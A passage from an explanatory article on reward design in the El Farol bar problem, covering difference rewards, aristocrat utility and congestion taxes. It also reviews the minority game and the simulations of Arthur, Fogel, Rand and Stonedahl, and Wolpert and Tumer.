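p₁ · G(agent on night 1) + … + p₇ · G(agent on night 7)

with all the other agents held where they are. Wolpert and Tumer named the result the aristocrat utility. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes it as the difference between an agent's actual action and its average action. An agent scores above zero if it did better for the group than it usually would have.

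The aristocrat utility has a self-consistency problem. Calculating it requires the agent's current probabilities, but these change as the agent learns from the new reward, so the reward is then based on outdated probabilities. Wolpert and Tumer mention that there are ways around this but find it easier to clamp the agent's action to a fixed guess at the average action, which gives an approximation. In the even spread, an agent that picks nights at random would get −0.005 from the aristocrat utility and −0.003 from the clamped version.

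An agent's choice this week also affects the other agents' rewards, which affect what they learn and where they go later. In their general theory, Wolpert and colleagues therefore clamp everything the agent's behavior influences, which they call its effect set, and prove that the resulting reward is aligned. They put the fixed values into the formula for G instead of replaying history without the agent, so they need no model of how the other agents would have reacted. For the bar, they treat the agent's own choices as its whole effect set, arguing that agents influence one another only through small changes in reward. The proof is exact for a single week, but extending it to many weeks of learning relies on this approximation.

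### The economist's tax

The difference reward can also be written as a visitor's equal share minus the total loss that the visitor causes the others. On a night with 24 visitors, each one's share is 0.018, and each one's presence lowers the shares of the other 23 by a total of 0.076, so the difference reward is 0.018 − 0.076 = −0.058. On a night with six visitors, the share is 0.368 and the loss to the other five is 0.334, which gives the 0.034 in the table.

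Economists have long proposed such charges. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) credits the idea to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920. A driver who enters a busy road pays for the delay they impose on everyone else, and so weighs that delay as if it were their own. Wolpert and Tumer note that clamping to nothing is close to what economists call endogenizing an externality, and they mention the Groves mechanism, a payment scheme that makes each participant bear the effect of their choices on the others.

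A tax has to work with what people already want. Tumer and Wolpert distinguish a designer who can assign the agents' rewards outright from one who can only add incentives to existing wants, as in an economy. The second designer has to find out what people want, and they may have reasons to hide it. Incentive payments also need funding. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies payments to participants who have private costs, when the payments must never exceed a budget. It finds that sharing by the Shapley value, a standard method that generalizes equal shares, may then leave no Nash equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice.

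A designer who sets the whole reward doesn't face these problems. At the best arrangement in the seven-night game, the 168 difference rewards add up to 1.23, while G is 13.24. At the even spread they add up to −9.76, while G is 3.08. Nobody has to cover the gap, because the rewards are only numbers used for learning. The agents can't leave the game, however low their rewards, whereas people who paid more than they received would refuse to take part. The designer can also subtract an average action to reduce noise, which Wolpert and Tumer say conventional mechanism design does not consider.

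### Peaks that are not the highest

Alignment guarantees only that no single agent can improve on an equilibrium. There may still be a better arrangement that agents can reach only if several of them move together. The seven-night game has no such worse equilibrium with 168 agents, but it does with 84. If the 84 agents spread out evenly, with 12 on each night, each receives a reward of −0.1347. An agent who moved to another night would receive −0.1348, so nobody moves. The week is then worth 11.37, but it would be worth 13.26 with six agents on each of six nights and 48 on the seventh. The even spread is also an equilibrium under the team reward, because the two rewards always have the same equilibria.

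This trap is shallow. A single move lowers G by only 0.0001, and if two agents from different nights joined the same third night, G would rise by 0.003. A little randomness in the agents' choices is enough to get them out. Hill and colleagues analyze a learning rule with such randomness. At each step, one randomly picked agent chooses again, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. If the agents receive their marginal contributions, the long-run probability of each arrangement is proportional to exp(G/τ). As τ approaches zero, nearly all the probability falls on the arrangements with the highest G. Hill and colleagues prove this for agents that choose which resources to cover, but the result depends only on G being the potential, which is also true of the bar.

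In the seven-night game, τ must be very close to zero. The best pattern becomes likelier than the even spread only when τ is below about 0.06, because there are about 10⁷⁴ times as many ways to assign 168 agents evenly to the nights as to produce the best pattern. The result also requires agents to move one at a time and to know what reward each untried night would give, and it sets no limit on how long the process takes. Agents in the bar simulations choose simultaneously and learn only from the nights they attend.

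Randomizing agents have another poor equilibrium. If all 168 pick nights at random, every night has the same expected difference reward, so no agent gains by favoring one night, and the week is worth about 3.50 on average. Piliouras and colleagues prove that equilibria of this type are generally unstable in games with a potential. They are saddle points, where G rises if several agents shift their probabilities slightly in the right combination. In the bar problem, G rises when a few agents begin to favor the same night.

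### The worst equilibrium

Researchers who study congestion games usually judge a reward rule by its worst equilibrium, and by that standard marginal contributions do rather badly when traffic consists of separate drivers. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated how far total travel time can exceed the minimum across all possible networks. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes others always produces the best outcome when traffic is a continuous flow, but with separate drivers the worst case can be worse than with no toll.

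| How delay grows with traffic | No toll | Toll equal to the harm to others | Best toll based on each road alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 |
| Up to the square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 |

The best arrangement is still an equilibrium under the toll, as alignment implies, but there are other equilibria, and some are worse than any that selfish drivers would reach without the toll. Earlier work had found that such tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows. Paccagnan and colleagues explain that this holds for a fixed network, while their worst cases use a different network for each number of drivers.

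Paccagnan and Marden found a similar ordering in a problem in which vehicles choose targets and each vehicle destroys its target with a probability of 0.8. The worst equilibrium was guaranteed to reach at least 55.6% of the best total with marginal contributions, 56.8% with equal shares and 68.8% with a rule they optimized to raise this guarantee. In 100,000 random examples with ten vehicles, the lowest results were 71.5%, 74.4% and 80.2%, respectively. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) reports that the team reward has the same worst-case guarantee as marginal contributions.

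These results limit what alignment can guarantee in general, but they have little bearing on the bar. An extra vehicle never makes a target harder to destroy, so selfish vehicles can waste effort but can't ruin a target for the others. Selfish agents can ruin the bar for one another. With 168 agents, equal shares lose most of the value, while even the worst stable arrangement under the difference reward yields the best total. With 84 agents, the even spread is an equilibrium under both rewards.

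Learners may also rarely reach the worst case. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) cautions that the measure may not represent expected performance. Piliouras and colleagues show that the standard examples used to establish worst-case figures for untolled congestion games rely on players being exactly indifferent between good and bad choices, and that natural learning processes move away from those equilibria. However, they did not analyze the tolled games, and the trap with 84 agents is an equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers its current choice.

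### What the designer has to know

The difference reward requires a formula for G and enough information to evaluate it. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) calls difference rewards a partial solution that scales poorly and needs privileged information. This is fair for many problems, but the amount of information needed depends on the structure of G. The bar's G is a sum over nights, so an agent that clamps to nothing needs only the attendance on the night it chose, however many agents or nights there are. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that the team reward requires more information than the difference reward in a large data network, because every router would need the throughput of the entire network at each step.

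The designer needs to know the capacity, c, and the formula for how the value of a night falls with crowding. If the formula is wrong, the agents will pursue the wrong total. When no formula exists, the designer has to estimate each agent's effect on the total from data.

The scheme can fail if agents lack attendance figures. Hill and colleagues consider agents that cannot observe one another and therefore calculate their contribution as if nobody else were there. In the games they study, which have diminishing returns from extra agents, the worst equilibrium normally achieves at least half the best total. If none of the n agents can observe the others, the guarantee falls to 1/n of the best total. These guarantees don't cover the bar, because its extra visitors do harm, but the missing information would be just as damaging there. Each agent would calculate a reward of 0.846 for every night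 and have no reason to prefer one to another.

### Who gets the good nights

The theory accounts for fairness only if G includes it. The best total requires 132 agents to attend on a worthless night, and the difference reward steers them there without compensation. This is harmless when the agents are programs that only control routers or satellites, but it matters if they stand for people.

Tumer and Wolpert's framework allows any G, including the utility of the worst-off agent. In the seven-night game, however, this choice would bring back the selfish outcome. Nobody can stay home, so the worst-off of 168 agents does best when every night has 24 visitors. Such a G would also be hard to learn from, because at the even spread, removing one agent doesn't help the worst-off, so every agent's difference reward would be zero. If G were based on each agent's average utility over many weeks, it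 would reward taking turns, but an agent's reward would then depend on a long history of choices.

A tax is another way to share the gains. In the best arrangement, the 36 agents on good nights would each pay 0.334, or about 12.0 in all. Dividing this equally among all 168 agents would give each a fixed payment of 0.071. Agents on the packed night would then end up with 0.071 and those on good nights with 0.106, compared with 0.018 for everyone under selfish play. Because the payment is the same wherever an agent goes, it doesn't change the incentives of the difference reward.

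## Simulations of selfish agents with one bar

In the earliest simulations of the bar, each agent acts in its own interest, and researchers record the attendance without designing the rewards. Researchers used these simulations to study which of the many possible outcomes adaptive agents reach and how long they take, two questions that the equilibrium analysis leaves open.

### Arthur's simulation

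Arthur wrote several dozen simple rules, each of which uses past weeks' attendance figures to forecast attendance for the coming week. He made many copies of each rule and randomly gave each of the 100 agents a set of, say, 6, 12 or 23. Each week then has three steps.

1. Each agent finds the rule in its own set that has lately been most accurate.
2. It goes to the bar if that rule forecasts fewer than 60 visitors and stays home if the forecast is higher.
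3. All the agents learn the attendance, and each updates the record of every rule it holds, including those it did not use.

Chance plays no part after the deal. The rules and the starting figures determine every later week.

One week can be worked out by hand. Arthur's sample attendance record ends with 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. In this example, an agent has three rules. Arthur doesn't say how he measured accuracy, so each rule is scored by adding up its errors over the last three weeks.

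| Rule | Error when 56 came | Error when 22 came | Error when 35 came | Total error | Forecast for this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 16 | 34 | 13 | 63 | 35 |
| Average of the last four weeks | 7 | 32 | 14 | 53 | 38 |
| Same as five weeks ago | 28 | 12 | 10 | 50 | 76 |

(Arthur's paper gives 49 as the forecast of the four-week average, but the last four figures average 38.) The five-week rule has the smallest total error, so the agent expects 76 people and stays home, although its other two rules forecast low attendance. If 44 people come, the five-week rule was wrong by 32 and the four-week average by only 6. Over the latest three weeks, the errors then total 54 for the five-week rule, 52 for the average and 56 for last week's figure. The agent switches to the average, which forecasts 39, and goes out the next week. The other 99 agents also re-score their rules against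 the figure of 44, which their choices produced.

In Arthur's runs, average attendance always converged to 60, while weekly attendance kept fluctuating around it. Regular cycles did not last, because if several agents expect a crowd based on one three weeks ago, they stay home and the crowd doesn't appear. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 visitors and 60% forecast fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing.

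Arthur argues that forecasting errors correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then look accurate, more agents would adopt them, and attendance would rise. He adds that making this argument mathematically exact "appears to be non-trivial".

### Average, fluctuation and value

Arthur reports the average attendance and plots the weekly swings, but he does not count how many good evenings his agents had. A bar can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Rand and Stonedahl (2007), in *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort*, point out that averaging a week of 59 visitors with a week of 61 makes little sense, since all 59 enjoy their evening and none of the 61 do. They instead count satisfied visitors, which means everyone present if the bar has room and zero if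 it is too full. The table compares some attendance patterns on all these measures, with points counted as +1 for a good evening out and −1 for a crowded one.

| Attendance | Average | Standard deviation | Points per week | Satisfied visitors per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 every week | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 59 and 61 in turn | 60 | 1 | −1 | 29.5 |
| 40 and 80 in turn | 60 | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Each agent goes with probability 0.6 | 60 | 4.9 | 0.65 | 30.3 |
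| Each agent goes with probability 0.5 | 50 | 5.0 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

If attendance alternates between 59 and 61, it averages exactly the bar's capacity of 60 and hardly fluctuates, but visitors have more bad evenings than good ones. When each agent goes with probability 0.5, ten places are empty in a typical week, and Rand and Stonedahl call the bar underused. Yet they count many more satisfied visitors in this case than when each agent goes with probability 0.6, which fills the bar to capacity on average.

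### Forecasters that evolve

Arthur expected agents with more intelligent forecasts to behave in much the same way. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline, 1999) tested this by letting each agent evolve its own forecasting rules. Each agent had ten rules, each a weighted sum of the attendance in up to ten past weeks plus a constant. Before each Thursday, the agent made one slightly altered copy of each rule, scored all 20 by their squared errors over the past 12 weeks, kept the best ten and repeated the process ten times. It then acted on the best rule's forecast.

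Fogel and colleagues ran this simulation 300 times for 982 weeks each. After the first hundred weeks, attendance averaged 56.3. Its standard deviation in a typical run was 17.6, more than three times that of the coin-flip baseline, and attendance did not settle near 60 in any run. Fogel and colleagues call the result chaos, but their statistical tests found no cycles or trends and no significant sign of chaos in the mathematical sense. A simple random process, in which the odds for next week depend only on this week's attendance, reproduced the long-run spread of attendance.

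They present this as a refutation of Arthur, but that is only partly right. Arthur claimed that average attendance converges, and his weekly figures also kept fluctuating. The gap between 56 and 60 is real but small. The large swings matter more, but Arthur gives no standard deviation to compare them with.

Rand and Stonedahl varied the number of generations for which agents could breed rules each week, from 0 to 20, and ran 30 simulations of 500 weeks at each setting. With no evolution, which is close to Arthur's set-up, average attendance over the last 100 weeks was 57.7. With ten generations it was 56.5, close to Fogel and colleagues' figure despite a different breeding method. As the number of generations rose, average attendance drifted down, the swings in attendance grew, and the number of satisfied visitors fell more clearly than average attendance did. All these averages fit an analytical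 result reported in *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol*, which places average attendance between half the population and the capacity, here between 50 and 60.

Rand and Stonedahl suggest that agents who search harder end up with similar rules because they all fit their rules to the same few weeks of data. These agents would then go out or stay home together, which could explain the growing swings in attendance. Rand and Stonedahl did not measure how similar the rules became, and they leave the cause of the swings to further study.

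Another possible reason why effort does not help is that the agents in all three simulations choose rules by how accurately the rules forecast attendance, not by how good the resulting evenings are. For example, a forecast of 61 when 59 people come is nearly perfect but keeps the agent at home on a good night, while a forecast of 10 when 55 come is far off but correctly sends the agent out. Breeding better forecasts therefore need not produce better decisions.

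### Learning from evenings instead of forecasts

Reinforcement learners learn from their payoffs instead of forecasting attendance. In Bell's simulation, 30 agents shared a bar with room for 18. The payoff was about 2 for a good evening there, 1 for staying home and 0 for a crowded evening. Some agents tracked the average payoff of each action and increasingly favored the better one, a standard method in computer science. Others used Erev and Roth's urn method, which Whitehead analyzed.

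Bell first put a single learner among 29 agents who each went with a fixed probability of 0.61, so that staying home was slightly better. The averaging learner soon learned this. The urn learner's probability of going instead rose to about 0.8, because a crowded evening gave a reward of 0 and so added nothing to the urn. The urn method was also sensitive to its starting point. Two runs whose initial probabilities differed by about 0.00001 had probabilities 0.72 apart after 10,000 rounds.

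When many agents learned at once, the ranking reversed. Urn learners quickly brought average attendance close to capacity, even though each learned slowly and erratically. Averaging learners overshot capacity. In one run, 15 of them shared the bar with 15 agents who each went 45% of the time. All 15 learners were soon going every week, and the bar was crowded 96% of the time. They took hundreds of rounds to begin reacting because a long-run average changes slowly. When Bell started all 30 agents as learners with a 0.60 probability of going, they soon moved away from that value and tended towards always or never going, the split that Whitehead's theorem predicts for urn learners.

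In *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), some learners did the opposite and abandoned the bar. Ten agents decided each round whether to pay a fixed price of 10 for an evening that was worth less the more crowded it was. Agents who averaged recent attendance kept coming, 5.74 of them in a typical round. Among no-regret learners, who shift weight towards whichever rule would have earned the most so far, attendance fell from 4.70 after 10 rounds to 0.95 after 100 and 0.10 after 1,000. Among Q-learners, who keep a running score for each action in each situation, attendance ended at 0.42.

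The simple agents had the highest attendance, filling more than half of the places that the population could take up. But Polenakis and colleagues also report the bar's profit and the combined welfare of bar and customers, and subtracting the profit from the combined welfare gives the customers' own result. Together, the simple agents lost about 20.5 points a round, because they paid 10 each for evenings worth about 6.4, while the no-regret learners lost about 0.2. Staying away was sensible at that price, so the result does not carry over to the plain one-bar game, where visiting a nearly empty bar is always better than staying home.

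### Volatility in the minority game

Physicists have studied the swings most closely in the minority game, where agents who pick the less popular of two sides win a point. Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave each agent two randomly drawn strategies in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. If agents remember the last m winning sides, a strategy is a table with 2^m rows, one for each possible history.

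The number of agents on a given side averages about half the population whatever the value of m, so the average can't be used to compare values of m. Physicists instead use the volatility, σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of the number of agents on one side and N is the total number of agents. If everyone tosses a fair coin, the volatility is 0.25, which gives a σ of about 5 for 101 agents. The best possible result, a split of 50 to 51 every time, gives a σ of 0.5.

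With 101 agents and short histories, σ was far above the coin-flip level. It was below that level at m = 5, reached its minimum at m = 6, and rose slowly back towards 5 with longer histories. Savit and colleagues repeated the runs with other numbers of agents and plotted the volatility against 2^m/N, the number of possible histories per agent. The points for all population sizes fell on nearly the same curve, with its lowest point near 0.5. A town of 1,001 agents should therefore do best with a history of about nine rounds, since 2⁹/1,001 is 0.51.

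Savit and colleagues describe the minimum as a phase change, by analogy with physical systems whose behavior changes abruptly at a critical point. With short histories, σ grows in proportion to N, so a town twice as large has swings twice as large and wastes the same share of its places. With long histories, σ grows only with the square root of N, as it would if everyone decided by flipping a coin.

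A single history, say "A, B, B", shows why short histories give worse results than chance. The first time it comes up, the agents have no evidence about it and split roughly in half. If B turns out to be the smaller side, every table that lists B for this history gains a point. The next time the history comes up, an agent will choose B if either of its two tables lists B, since that table now has the better score. Only the quarter of agents whose tables both list A will choose A, so about 75% choose B, and B loses. The tables that list A then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the agents split roughly evenly the next time. With few possible histories, each one recurs often, and on half of its occurrences about 75% of the agents choose the same side.

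*The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, by Manuca, Li and colleagues, includes a control in which each agent had only one strategy and so could not adapt. The value of σ then scattered around the coin-flip level at every m. Both the stampedes and the coordination come from agents switching between strategies in response to the same record.

Agents also have nothing to learn from a short history. Savit and colleagues found that, with m = 4, none of the 16 possible histories made either side likelier to win next, so no agent could win more than half the time. Histories of five rounds did help predict the winning side, but agents with a memory of four could not use them. In finance, a market is called efficient when past prices can't be used to predict future ones. In this game, Savit and colleagues write, "the commons suffer" in the efficient range.

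How much a shared resource suffers depends on the payoffs. In the minority game with 101 agents, coin flips produce about 46.5 winners a round out of a possible 50, a loss of 7%. In the one-bar game, swings of almost the same size destroy practically all of the bar's value, because people who stay home gain nothing when the bar is too full, whereas in the minority game they win. Volatility results from the minority game therefore don't directly show how much the bar is worth to its visitors.

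### Crowds and opposing crowds

In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues explain the whole curve by counting the agents who use each strategy. Agents who share a strategy form a crowd, because they always make the same choice. Every strategy has an opposite, whose table lists the other side in every row, and the agents who use it form the anticrowd. If 20 agents use a strategy and 18 use its opposite, most of them cancel out and the pair moves the balance by only two agents, compared with 18 if only two agents use the opposite. Each pair adds a quarter of the squared difference between its crowds to the variance σ², which comes to 1 in the first case and 81 in the second.

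Hart and colleagues count only strategies that are either opposites or unrelated, of which there are 2^(m + 1). With m = 2 there are eight, so many of the 101 agents use the same strategy. They crowd into the one with the best record, and hardly any use its opposite, which has the worst record, so few opposing choices offset the crowd's. At m = 5 or 6, a popular strategy's opposite also tends to be popular, and the two crowds' choices largely cancel out. With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, so few agents share one, and their choices are almost as independent as coin flips.

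For short histories, the theory gives simple formulas for a higher and a lower estimate of σ. The higher one assumes that the opposite of the most popular strategy is always the least popular, and the lower one assumes that a strategy's popularity is unrelated to that of its opposite. Hart and colleagues' simulated runs tend to fall between the two. For 101 agents with two strategies each, the formulas give these values.

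| Length of history, m | Lower estimate of σ | Higher estimate of σ | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

Hart and colleagues call their crowd theory quantitative, while the review *Minority Games* (2008) describes it as a qualitative explanation and uses methods from statistical physics for a full solution. The theory agrees with simulations partly because of how Hart and colleagues tested it. In their first check, they took the number of users of each strategy from the simulation itself, which shows that the crowds account for the swings but does not predict how large the crowds will be.

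### Learners in the minority game

Agents who learn their own strategies can avoid the stampedes only under some settings. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, simulated 101 Q-learners who knew how many people had gone to the bar in the previous round. A temperature τ set how often they tried the action with the lower score.

| Temperature τ | Result |
|---|---|
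| Close to 0 | Repeating patterns, about as wasteful as coin flips |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | A 50–51 split in every round |
| 0.5 | Worse than coin flips |
| Above about 5 | The same as coin flips |

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes how agents behave in the perfect split. Nearly all of them settle into fixed preferences, while one "pathetic individual" keeps switching. If 50 agents go and 50 stay home, whichever side the switching agent joins becomes the majority and loses. That agent never wins, but its switching lets the other two groups take turns winning, and the agents' combined winnings are as high as they can be.

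According to the same review, earlier attempts with reinforcement learning left large, persistent fluctuations because each agent considered only its own past actions, not the others'. Zheng and colleagues' agents were equally selfish but did better because they had more information and a suitable amount of randomness.

### What the modeller puts in

Every result in these simulations depends on the modeller's choices. Arthur points out that if all his rules could only forecast fewer than 60 visitors, all 100 agents would come every week. He later wrote that the pattern holds as long as the forecasts are reasonably diverse, so the modeller partly supplies the diversity that keeps the bar from overflowing. Arthur's paper lists only some of its rules, so other researchers cannot repeat the run exactly. Fogel and colleagues, whose own rules were partly arbitrary, say that the outcome of such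 simulations depends strictly on what the investigator programmed.

The results also depend on how the agents evolve. When Fogel and colleagues' agents evolved their forecasts privately, attendance swung wildly. Challet and Zhang instead applied evolution to the population of the minority game, occasionally replacing the worst player with a copy of the best that had one strategy changed, and the swings shrank. When they made the copies exact, the population filled with near-identical players and the waste was enormous. *Evolutionary Dynamics and the Phase Structure of the Minority Game* also reports that letting strategies evolve sharply reduces volatility when histories are short.

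Results also depend on how long a simulation runs. Bell's averaging learners seemed to be failing in the early rounds, but they had recovered by round 5,000 in the runs where all 30 agents learned. Zheng and colleagues discarded the first 50,000 rounds before measuring volatility. At one evening a week, those rounds would take more than 950 years, so a real town would see only the unsettled early period.

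A simulation also can't show which rules people use. No people took part in Rand and Stonedahl's study, despite its subtitle, "Why people fail to use bars efficiently". Its agents forecast attendance with weighted sums of ten past figures, and a genetic algorithm recombined these sums every week. A person deciding whether to go out on a Thursday may remember little more than last week's crowd.

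## The seven-night simulations that compared three rewards

The one-bar simulations varied how agents learned but kept their payoffs the same. In 1999, Wolpert and colleagues instead gave every agent in the seven-night game the same learning method and changed only the reward it received at the end of each week.

### The set-up

The game had 168 agents and a capacity of six a night. In one version all seven nights had equal value, and in the other only one night had any value. For each version, Wolpert and colleagues compared populations that learned from the equal-share reward, the team reward and the difference reward, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

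An agent kept seven numbers, its estimates of the reward it would get on each night. Every week then followed the same steps.

1. The agent picked a night at random, with odds that favored the nights with higher estimates. The probability of a night was proportional to exp(estimate/T), where T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is.
2. After the week, the agent received its reward.
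3. It moved its estimate for the night it had attended part of the way towards that reward and left the other six estimates alone.
4. The temperature fell slightly.

If an agent's estimate for Friday is 0.06 higher than its estimate for Monday, it is 1.8 times as likely to pick Friday as Monday at a temperature of 0.1, and about 400 times as likely at 0.01. The agents therefore tried all the nights at first and later settled on the ones that had given the highest rewards.

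Arthur's agents forecast attendance, but an agent of this kind doesn't, and it has no representation of other agents. Computer scientists call it an independent learner. Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning rate, temperature and cooling schedule for all three rewards.

### What each reward achieved

Wolpert and colleagues show week 2,000, a typical week in the version where all nights counted equally. The table compares each population's average group reward with the best possible total of 13.24 and lists the time each took to reach the best performance.

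| Reward | Average group reward | Share of the best total | Weeks to converge, all nights equal | Weeks to converge, one valuable night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | 99% | under 220 | about 250 |
| Team reward | 6.01 | 45% | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Equal shares | 3.25 | 25% | never | never |

The figures in the top row come from the paper's convergence times for the team reward and its statement that these were more than 30 times and 5 times as long as those for the difference reward. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a conference paper by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer on the same experiment, gives the second ratio as "more than 4 times".

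With the difference reward, six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. In theory, this is the best arrangement, worth 13.24. The reported average was slightly lower, at 13.05, but small deviations in attendance are enough to explain the gap. For example, a week would be worth 13.06 if three of the six uncrowded nights had five visitors and the other three had seven.

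Under the team reward, the agents also reached the best arrangement, but it took them 6,500 weeks. At one visit a week, that is 125 years, compared with about four years under the difference reward. The figure of 6.01 reflects this slow learning, because by week 2,000 the agents were less than a third of the way there. Wolpert and colleagues add that the team reward's eventual success agrees with what Crites found when he used it to train controllers for a bank of elevators.

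Tumer and Wolpert later described the difference reward's results in the bar problem as "orders of magnitude" better than the team reward's. That is a fair description of how much faster agents learned in the version with seven equal nights, but not of how much more the week was worth. At week 2,000, the week was worth about twice as much under the difference reward as under the team reward, and after 6,500 weeks it was worth the same under both.

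### How the agents learned opposite lessons

The agents first picked nights roughly at random, so some nights were fuller than others by chance. Suppose 20 agents turn up on Monday and 28 on Friday. Under equal shares, each visitor gets 0.036 on Monday and 0.009 on Friday. Agents learn that Monday is better, some of them switch, and the crowds even out. Under the difference reward, a visitor gets −0.087 on Monday and −0.037 on Friday, because one more person does less harm on the more overcrowded night. Agents learn to prefer Friday, which becomes still more attractive as it fills, so a chance surplus grows into a packed night that nobody chose in advance.

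The team reward favors the same choice, but agents have trouble learning it because other agents' choices also affect the reward. Choosing a night with 20 other visitors over one with 28 changes the group reward by about 0.05. When everyone picks at random, the group reward has a standard deviation of 0.24 from week to week, nearly five times as much.

Wolpert and Tumer worked out how much noise the difference reward removes when every night has 24 visitors. An agent's team reward depends on whether each of the other 167 agents attends each of the seven nights. Its difference reward depends only on attendance on its own night, which removes six sevenths of these influences. The subtraction also makes each remaining influence about nine times weaker. From this they calculate that learnability improves by a factor of 11, but with 168 agents and a capacity of six their formula gives about 23.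 Neither figure matches the measured speed-ups, which were 5 in one version of the game and more than 30 in the other. Learnability compares how clear the two reward signals are in a single situation, while the time a population takes to converge also depends on the situations it passes through along the way.

That process is shorter when only one night has value. The valuable night starts with about 24 visitors, and each agent only has to learn whether to attend. With seven equal nights, the agents also have to settle on one night to sacrifice, and until they do, the nights look much alike. This probably explains why the team reward took five times as long with seven equal nights.

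### Why equal shares got worse with practice

Populations that learned from equal shares did badly from the start, and their group reward declined over the runs. Wolpert and colleagues report a group reward of 3.25 at week 2,000, between the 3.50 that random picks produce on average and the 3.08 of an even spread. Learning had left the group with about 7% less than if the agents had ignored their rewards and picked at random.

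The decline is much steeper when only one night has value, because all the agents learn to attend that night. The table shows the effect as they learn.

| Visitors on the valuable night | Reward of each visitor | Group reward |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.128 | 3.08 |
| 36 | 0.017 | 0.62 |
| 48 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

The valuable night always gives a higher reward than the others, though its advantage shrinks as the crowd grows. At a high temperature this advantage would barely affect the agents' choices, but the temperature falls throughout the run, so small differences come to decide them. Cooling helps agents with an aligned reward settle on a good arrangement, but with this reward it moves them further toward a bad one.

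### More agents

Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the version with one valuable night and recorded the group reward at week 2,000. Equal shares did poorly at every size they tried. The team reward worked well with few agents but did worse as the population grew, because each agent's effect on the reward became harder to distinguish from the effects of the others. They report that this problem was significantly worse with seven equal nights. The number of agents had no appreciable effect on the results with the difference reward.

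This result matters more for applications than the comparison at 168 agents. With only a few agents, a designer could give everyone the team reward and not bother working out a better one, so the case for the difference reward depends on large populations.

### What to subtract

The 1999 experiments calculated the difference reward by removing the agent from the week. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer tested the two other replacements for the agent's action in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*. One had the agent attend every night, and the other used the average action, which counts the agent as one seventh of a visitor on each night.

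This game had 60 agents and a capacity of three. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and 42 on the seventh, for a total of 6.62, while an even spread gives about 3.45. Wolpert and Tumer also changed the learner by keeping the temperature constant, making each estimate an average of past rewards weighted toward recent weeks, and starting every run with a training period of random choices. They averaged results over 100 runs of 500 weeks each.

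| Reward | Result within 500 weeks |
|---|---|
| Difference reward, average action subtracted | Quickly reached the best total |
| Difference reward, agent removed | Quickly reached a good total |
| Difference reward, agent on every night | Poor |
| Team reward | Poor |

The version that puts the agent on every night fails because the subtraction cancels the agent's own night, which the agent attends in both terms. What remains is the sum of the harm that one extra visitor would do on each of the other six nights. The agent thus learns about its own night only indirectly, from a total that other agents are constantly changing.

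Subtracting the average action works best because it makes the reward a comparison between nights. The agent's reward is close to the effect of one more visitor on its own night minus the average of that effect over all seven nights. If the whole week becomes more crowded, both parts change together and the reward stays about the same. The reward is positive when an extra visitor has a better effect on the agent's night than on the average night.

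Agents do not keep choosing at random, however. Once an agent settles on Tuesdays, its average action is one visitor on Tuesday and none on any other night, so subtracting one seventh of a visitor from each night is no longer right. In a companion paper, *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that this guess should be more accurate early in a run than later. The reward based on it still performed near the optimum, perhaps because agents most need a clear signal before they have specialized.

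The scaling results resembled those of 1999. Under the team reward, the group reward at week 500 fell as the number of agents rose. It still fell under the difference rewards, but much less, and not equally for all of them.

### Several nights a week

Wolpert and Tumer then let each agent choose among seven fixed attendance patterns. With three nights a week, for example, the patterns were nights one to three, nights two to four and so on, wrapping round to the start of the week. They tried every number of nights from one to six and raised the capacity from 3 to 15 to keep the crowding similar.

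Subtracting the average action gave good results however many nights a week the agents attended. As that number increased, removing the agent did slightly worse and the team reward did much worse. The reward that counts the agent as attending every night improved steadily, and at six nights a week it did as well as the best reward. An agent that goes out six nights a week has an average action of six sevenths of a visitor each night, which is nearly the same as attending every night. The best action to subtract is therefore the one closest to what a typical agent does, and a designer who knows little about the agents' habits may choose badly.

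The simulations also varied the temperature. The reward that subtracts the average action worked over a wide range, until the temperature was so high that the agents chose almost at random. The reward that removes the agent needed more exploration and worked over a narrower range. The other two rewards performed well only within a small range, and their best results were lower. In a system that has to run unattended, this tolerance may matter as much as speed.

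### The aristocrat utility and the economist's charge

The most promising reward in theory is the aristocrat utility, which is the group reward minus its average over the agent's own possible actions. Wolpert and Tumer tested it in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), along with a new variant of the difference reward. They report that both did significantly better than their earlier rewards, which had already beaten the team reward. Both also did substantially better than "perhaps the most natural version" of endogenizing externalities, the economist's technique of charging people for the costs they impose on others.

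This result is not evidence against taxes. Removing the agent from the calculation is close to charging a tax, and the two newer rewards create exactly the same incentives. They performed better because simple learners could detect those incentives faster. Drivers can read a toll on a sign, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a toll would work on people.

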